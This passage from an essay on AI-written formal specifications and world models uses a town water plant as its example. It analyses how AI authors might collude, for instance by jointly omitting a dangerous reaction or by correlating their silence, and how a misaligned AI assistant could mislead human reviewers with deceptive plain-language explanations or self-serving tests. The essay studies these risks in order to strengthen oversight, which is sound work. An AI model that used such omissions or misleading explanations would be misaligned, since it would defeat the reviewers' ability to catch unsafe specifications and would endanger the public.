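Some systems stop when their programs disagree, so they don't have to work out which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the results differed.

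The plant could close its outlet in the same way and supply stored water for a while. But world models will differ on thousands of small points, so a plant that stopped for every difference would never run. The engineers could ignore differences that don't affect whether the controller is safe, but they would need a reliable way to tell which differences those are. Wheeler's trial with tcc shows how much work even two disagreements can take to resolve, even with an exact standard to compare against.

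Disagreements are most useful when someone can test them. If one AI claims that the disinfectant reacts with farm run-off, a laboratory can mix the two in warm water and measure what forms, so the town doesn't need to trust the AI. The town could also reward AIs for finding reactions that the others missed, since a false claim would waste only a laboratory test. Testing works less well for disagreements about what counts as harm, which people have to settle.

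If nobody reports a missing reaction, the town learns less. All the AIs may have looked carefully and found nothing, or they may all have the same gap in their knowledge. They might also have found the reaction and decided not to mention it.

### Collusion

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposes an arrangement in which AIs would have little opportunity to work together against people. Some systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, others carry out small tasks, and others monitor the results. People direct the whole process. Drexler allows that very capable models could fill any of these roles.

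Several features of the arrangement would make collusion harder. A system that proposes a plan can't count on its being used, because the arrangement produces many plans and discards most of them. Its plans also have to be understandable to other systems, and Drexler suggests rejecting any that are poorly explained. The systems that carry out tasks have fixed budgets and deadlines, which limit what they could contribute to a long conspiracy.

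Drexler also argues that language models produce varied responses to prompts and are not agents pursuing goals of their own. This argument is weaker for the general-purpose agents that ARIA now expects to draft models and specifications. One reader of his post objected that even if each system were mostly aligned, the arrangement as a whole might not be, since every part of it could, for example, push for a larger budget.

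Another reader thought that collusion would be too risky for the AIs, because a lie leaves a record and people will stop using a model they catch lying. The reader compared each AI to a prisoner being questioned alongside ten or twenty strangers who share little of its background. Suppose ten AIs know about the missing reaction, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 11% (0.8¹⁰) if they decide independently, but 80% if they are copies that always make the same decision.

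The reader's argument therefore depends on the AIs having little in common, and the studies of correlated errors give reason to doubt that. Yudkowsky had pointed out about Christiano's genies that similar AIs might not need to communicate to coordinate. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that training one model on another's output can make the two even more alike.

Saboteurs also have to choose the same flaw. If the verifier proves safety in all three models, an omission helps a saboteur only if every model has it. If there were 200 reactions whose omission would be dangerous, and three hostile AIs each left one out at random, the chance that they all chose the same one would be 1 in 200², or 1 in 40,000. But each would look for the reaction whose absence the town's chemists were least likely to notice, and three similar AIs might well choose the same one.

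The town could make this harder by borrowing Wheeler's idea of a secret compiler. It could commission an extra model without telling the other authors who would write it or what information that author would have. If the extra author were another frontier AI, the others might still guess what it would leave out. A team of chemists working from their own measurements of the river would be harder to predict, and might also find a reaction that isn't in anything the AIs have read.

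## Human approval of specifications: can people tell when a definition of harm is wrong?

Another reply is that people can keep the final say over a specification, however many AIs help write it. They would review the AIs' draft and formally accept it, a step known as ratification, before anyone used it in a proof. This reply denies premise 3 of the circularity objection, that a misaligned author could get errors past reviewers. Experiments so far suggest that people find errors fairly well when they can compare a specification with a clear description of what it should say, but badly when they have to work out for themselves everything it allows.

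### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications, like world models, by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges rates the system's safety by intuition.
- Level 2: a specification in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets.
- Level 3: formal specifications that people write by hand, for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
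- Level 4: a specification in formal logic, in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts.
- Level 5: a formal specification made of parts that AI writes and people audit.
- Level 6: a formal specification of comprehensive safety properties, which people write by hand with substantial effort.
- Level 7: a complete formal statement of everything people might want, in every situation.

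Engineers already work at level 3 when they write limits that keep a drone inside a safe region. Level 6 would also not need an AI author, but only if people could write that much themselves. At levels 2 and 4, part of a specification's meaning is encoded in a network that nobody can read, so people can approve the text without knowing exactly what it requires. The reply therefore depends on level 5, where AI writes the specification and people vouch for every part.

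People can correctly approve every part of a specification and still miss that something has been left out. The town's chemists could confirm that each of the plant's forty limits is right, and the specification would still have no limit for the toxic by-product. Somebody also has to check whether the parts together define harm adequately.

### What approval has to establish

Before accepting a specification, reviewers need to know that it means what they think it means and that it covers the harms they care about. The people who will bear the risk also have to accept the amount of risk the specification allows.

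Even short instructions can be read in more than one way. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person would expect the result to keep a single 2, and another would expect both to be removed. At the plant, a rule that the average level of a chemical must stay below its limit could refer to an hour or a year, and a yearly average could meet the limit even if the water was poisonous for an afternoon. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's head. But a town has thousands of users, and none of them has a complete definition of safe water in mind.

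These questions matter more as AI gets better at proofs, because trust then concentrates in the specification and its assumptions, as Ammann observed.

### How well people read formal specifications

Many engineers write specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must happen and when. For example, G[0,60](c < 4) requires the disinfectant level c to stay below 4 mg per litre throughout the next 60 minutes. If the G were an F, the formula would require this only at some moment during the hour, so the level could be dangerous for the rest of it.

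In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can tell what such formulas allow. They showed 62 people a simple grid-based game of capture the flag, with a specification for the blue team's moves. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for right answers.

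The participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants approved most of the valid specifications, but also most of those that allowed blue to lose. For a town deciding whether to switch on a controller, approving a faulty specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

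Putting the formulas into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols each.

Most of the participants were members of the public new to both the logic and the game, and the town's chemists would know their plant far better than the participants knew the game. But knowing the subject can also lead to mistakes. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter, in which trained readers of another formal language fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real things. Reviewers of Dalrymple's sample specification could similarly assume that "Harmed" has its ordinary meaning, without checking the definition.

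In a follow-up experiment, reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge similar specifications, this time with only two possible answers. To help them judge, the researchers had some participants support each answer with examples. Participants in this group had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a specification to approve it, or a losing route that obeyed it to reject it.

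| Group | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, with software checking that each route obeyed the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so drawing examples took much longer without clearly helping. Among people shown a faulty specification, those who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that actually obeyed it than those who rightly rejected it. They had found examples of the specification working, but not one that would have shown it failing. One participant took a better approach by imagining a robot that was "trying to get tagged". Reviewers of an AI-written specification similarly need to look for the worst thing it permits.

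The tendency to approve did not clearly reappear in this experiment, so it may depend on the task. Neither experiment tested professional reviewers with weeks to spend on one document. Still, 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, is far too low for approving a specification meant to keep a water supply safe.

### What expert reviewers catch

Experts do much better when they have something to compare the specification with. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used AI to write Lean specifications for 3,037 programming exercises. Each specification had two versions, one that described a correct answer and one that a computer could run to test an answer. Software then tried to prove that the two versions agreed. Separately, a person experienced in Lean compared 300 of the exercises with their specifications, without AI help.

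Between them, the review and the proof attempts found 14 faulty specifications among the 300:

| How the fault came to light | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Human review only | 9 |
| Both | 3 |
| Proof attempt only | 2 |

In the nine that only the reviewer caught, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed had succeeded. This is good evidence that human review catches errors that proofs can't. But the reviewer had approved the two that only the proof attempts exposed. In one of these, Lean grouped the symbols differently from how a person would naturally read them, and the specification rejected every possible answer.

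The reviewer had caught three of the five faults that the proof attempts exposed. If the reviewer had caught 60% of all faults, about 20 of the 300 specifications would have been wrong, and six would still be undetected. Five faults are too few for a reliable estimate, and some kinds of fault are easier to see than others, but the calculation is a reason to keep looking for faults after a careful review.

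Wang and colleagues also trained two models to write specifications and had experts review 100 that had passed all the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, and in every case the AI had left out a restriction on the inputs. Random tests had missed these faults because they rarely included inputs near the missing boundary.

So people can notice a missing line. But the experts in this study could go clause by clause through a written exercise that stated each restriction, and the town has no such text for the river.

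Faults also add up when a specification has many parts. Suppose the plant's specification has 50 parts, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the faults are independent. The chance that the whole specification is right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If reviewers found and corrected 60% of the faults, that chance would rise to about 13%. To reach 95%, each part could have at most about a 0.1% chance of being wrong after review.

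Asking experts whether a specification looks good is a weaker check. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained programmers rated AI-written specifications about as highly as reference ones. This shows that the specifications were readable and convincing, but a dishonest author would also try to make a faulty specification convincing.

### Testing a specification against examples

Lahiri proposes measuring a specification's quality with examples of right and wrong results, before anyone has written the program. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct result in the set. To measure its completeness, software alters the correct results to make wrong ones and counts how many of them the specification rejects:

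completeness = wrong results rejected / wrong results tried.

Lahiri reports that automated tests found several specifications that people had labelled wrongly. One, written by GPT-4, was for a program that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But an empty answer always satisfied it, even when the lists had elements in common.

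At the plant, the chemists could start with records of water they know is safe and check that the specification accepts them all. They could then alter the records, raising each of the forty listed chemicals above its limit, one at a time. The specification would reject all forty altered records, for a completeness score of 100%. If they also tried ten poisons not on the list, the score would fall to 40 out of 50, or 80%.

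The score therefore depends on who chooses the wrong results. An AI trying to protect a gap in its own specification would alter only the listed chemicals. The chemists could instead take their poisons from a toxicology handbook that predates the AI. If the handbook included the by-product, they would discover that the specification needs another limit, though the model would still lack the reaction that produces it.

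Examples can also help people decide whether a program is correct. A system called TiCoder has an AI write several versions of a program, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and the programs were short, but the gain was much larger than Hurley and colleagues saw when people had to find their own examples. This is likely because TiCoder's users judged only one case at a time, and the software had already chosen a case that mattered.

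The same idea could select a whole specification. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that works out a formula from a person's answers to plain-language questions and their judgements of particular sequences of events. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidate formulas. The right specification must be among the candidates, and the method assumes a limit on the specification's length. It has not yet been tested with human users.

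### When the assistant is the suspect

Most proposals for better review involve more help from AI. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such help gives a misaligned AI a new way to mislead reviewers about a draft that it or a similar AI had written.

Even honest help from an AI can be least useful when the AI is wrong, which is when people most need help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them considerably more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but gave no meaningful benefit on the 76 it had got wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, showed less sign of relying on it too much. The AI in this study wasn't trying to deceive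 anyone, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would fare against one that was.

**Counterexamples.** Suppose one of the forty limits should be 0.01 mg per litre but is 0.1 in the draft. An AI could show the chemists a day on which the level reaches 0.09 and the specification allows it. They would recognise this as nine times the safe level, and they can check the case themselves without trusting the AI. But if the AI reports that it looked hard and found no counterexamples, their only evidence is its report. It could also overwhelm them with hundreds of trivial cases.

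Ordinary software can do some of this work. Using STL, it can calculate how close a day's readings come to breaking a rule. If the rule is that the disinfectant must stay below 4.0 mg, and the highest reading is 3.9 mg, the margin is 0.1 mg. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing reviewers a varied set of these near misses, though they haven't tested whether this helps.

**Cases where two drafts differ.** Proof software can look for a day that one draft allows and the other forbids, whoever wrote them. This aid is the least vulnerable to a dishonest assistant, as long as the town gets its drafts from separate authors. If one AI writes both, it can leave the same thing out of both, and even separate AIs share many blind spots. Comparing drafts may also counter reviewers' tendency to approve, because they have to choose between versions. Siu and colleagues recommend trying this.

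*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes that AI explain each formula in words, matching its parts to the original requirement, so that people without training can judge it. This is the easiest aid for a dishonest AI to abuse, because it can describe the specification the town wanted instead of the one it wrote. A program that translates symbols by fixed rules can't do this, but direct translation into English didn't make people more accurate in Siu and colleagues' experiment. The same paper also discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, which can't describe a different specification either.

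**Simulation.** Reviewers can also watch simulated examples of the behaviour a specification allows. STL Debugger generates example behaviours and plots or animates them, so that users can see where a formula departs from what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that the tool helped even people trained in logic correct their own draft rules about dangerous traffic situations. If the simulation runs on an AI's world model, however, reviewers see only what that model can produce.

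### A wrong limit and a missing reaction

These aids are much better at revealing a wrong limit than the missing reaction:

| Aid | Would it reveal the wrong limit? | Would it reveal the missing reaction? | Does it work if the assisting AI is the suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples from the world model | Probably | No | People can check what the AI reports, but not what it leaves out |
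| Cases where two drafts differ | Yes, unless both have the same mistake | Only if the drafts include world models and one has the reaction | Yes, with separate authors and ordinary software to compare the drafts |
| Plain-language translation | Yes, to a reader who knows the right figure | No | Only if fixed rules produce the wording |
| Simulation with the world model | Yes, if someone looks at that chemical | No | Only if people trust the model and choose the conditions |
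| Laboratory trial with river water | No | Yes, if the water is warm and someone looks for unexpected compounds | Yes, if people choose the conditions |

Most of the aids don't reveal the reaction because they work out the consequences of a model that doesn't include it. A laboratory trial doesn't depend on the model, but it can't establish what the limit for the by-product should be, so the town needs toxicologists for that.

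The town could also write the specification so that gaps do less damage. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications, which demand more than safety strictly requires. The town could list the substances it allows and forbid everything else, instead of listing forty chemicals to limit. The by-product would break this specification even if nobody had thought of it. The proof would still succeed, because the model would still predict that no by-product forms, but a laboratory that found an unknown compound in the water would have grounds to stop the plant. But river water contains many harmless substances, and each one missing from the list could stop the plant for no good reason.

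The town could test its human reviewers with planted mistakes before relying on them, just as it could test an AI reviewer by deleting known reactions. People who know that a draft contains mistakes may also be less inclined to approve it.

### Can reviewers keep up?

AI can write documents far faster than people can carefully review them. The usual reply is that people need to read only the specification, which is much shorter than the proof. In Wang and colleagues' 300 exercises, the median proof that a program met its specification was about 160 lines long overall and 365 lines long for hard exercises.

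People can also reuse a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once a satisfactory one exists, checking each new AI system against it will take much less work. If the town tests 100 versions of its controller against one specification, the chemists need to review that specification only once.

This is a strong reply, but people may have to read more than the specification itself to understand it. *MechAlign* (2026) describes a review of 201 formal theorems in OpenAI's mathematics projects, where reviewers had to trace definitions elsewhere in the files to establish what each statement meant. Dalrymple's sample specification fits on one line, but anyone approving it would also have to read the definition of "Harmed" and the whole world model.

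AI may also write longer specifications than it needs to. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares a human's and an AI's specifications for a tool that looks up customers' details. Both were correct, but the AI's was much longer because it repeated checks that belonged to other tools. The town could ask for a shorter version and have proof software confirm that it is at least as strict. The chemists would then have to understand only the shorter version.

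The world model is harder to shorten. A chemist who spent five minutes reviewing each of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 compounds would need about 412 hours, or ten working weeks. A town could have this done once, but not every time an AI revised the model. The objection about pace is therefore fairly weak for specifications but stronger for the world models they depend on.

### Who accepts the risk

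The one in 10,000 figure in Dalrymple's sample specification is a choice about how much danger is acceptable, and chemists have no special authority to make it for everyone else. A stricter figure might raise water bills, while a looser one might mostly endanger infants and people who are already ill. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a specification should express society's criteria for risk, ideally set through collective deliberation. They see written specifications as an advantage because regulators and other outsiders can read and challenge them.

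Ammann hopes to develop ways for varied groups to discuss acceptable risks, and mathematical methods for combining their preferences even when some are uncertain. The town would also have to monitor who prepares the discussion, because an AI that summarised the options for residents could influence the result as easily as one that wrote the specification.

Residents can legitimately decide how much risk to accept, but a vote can't establish whether disinfectant reacts with farm run-off. Residents may still know things the experts don't. Ammann wants tools that draw out knowledge "held across multiple parties", and a public meeting can do the same. A farmer who sprays the fields in August might be the only person there who could tell the chemists which compound to test.
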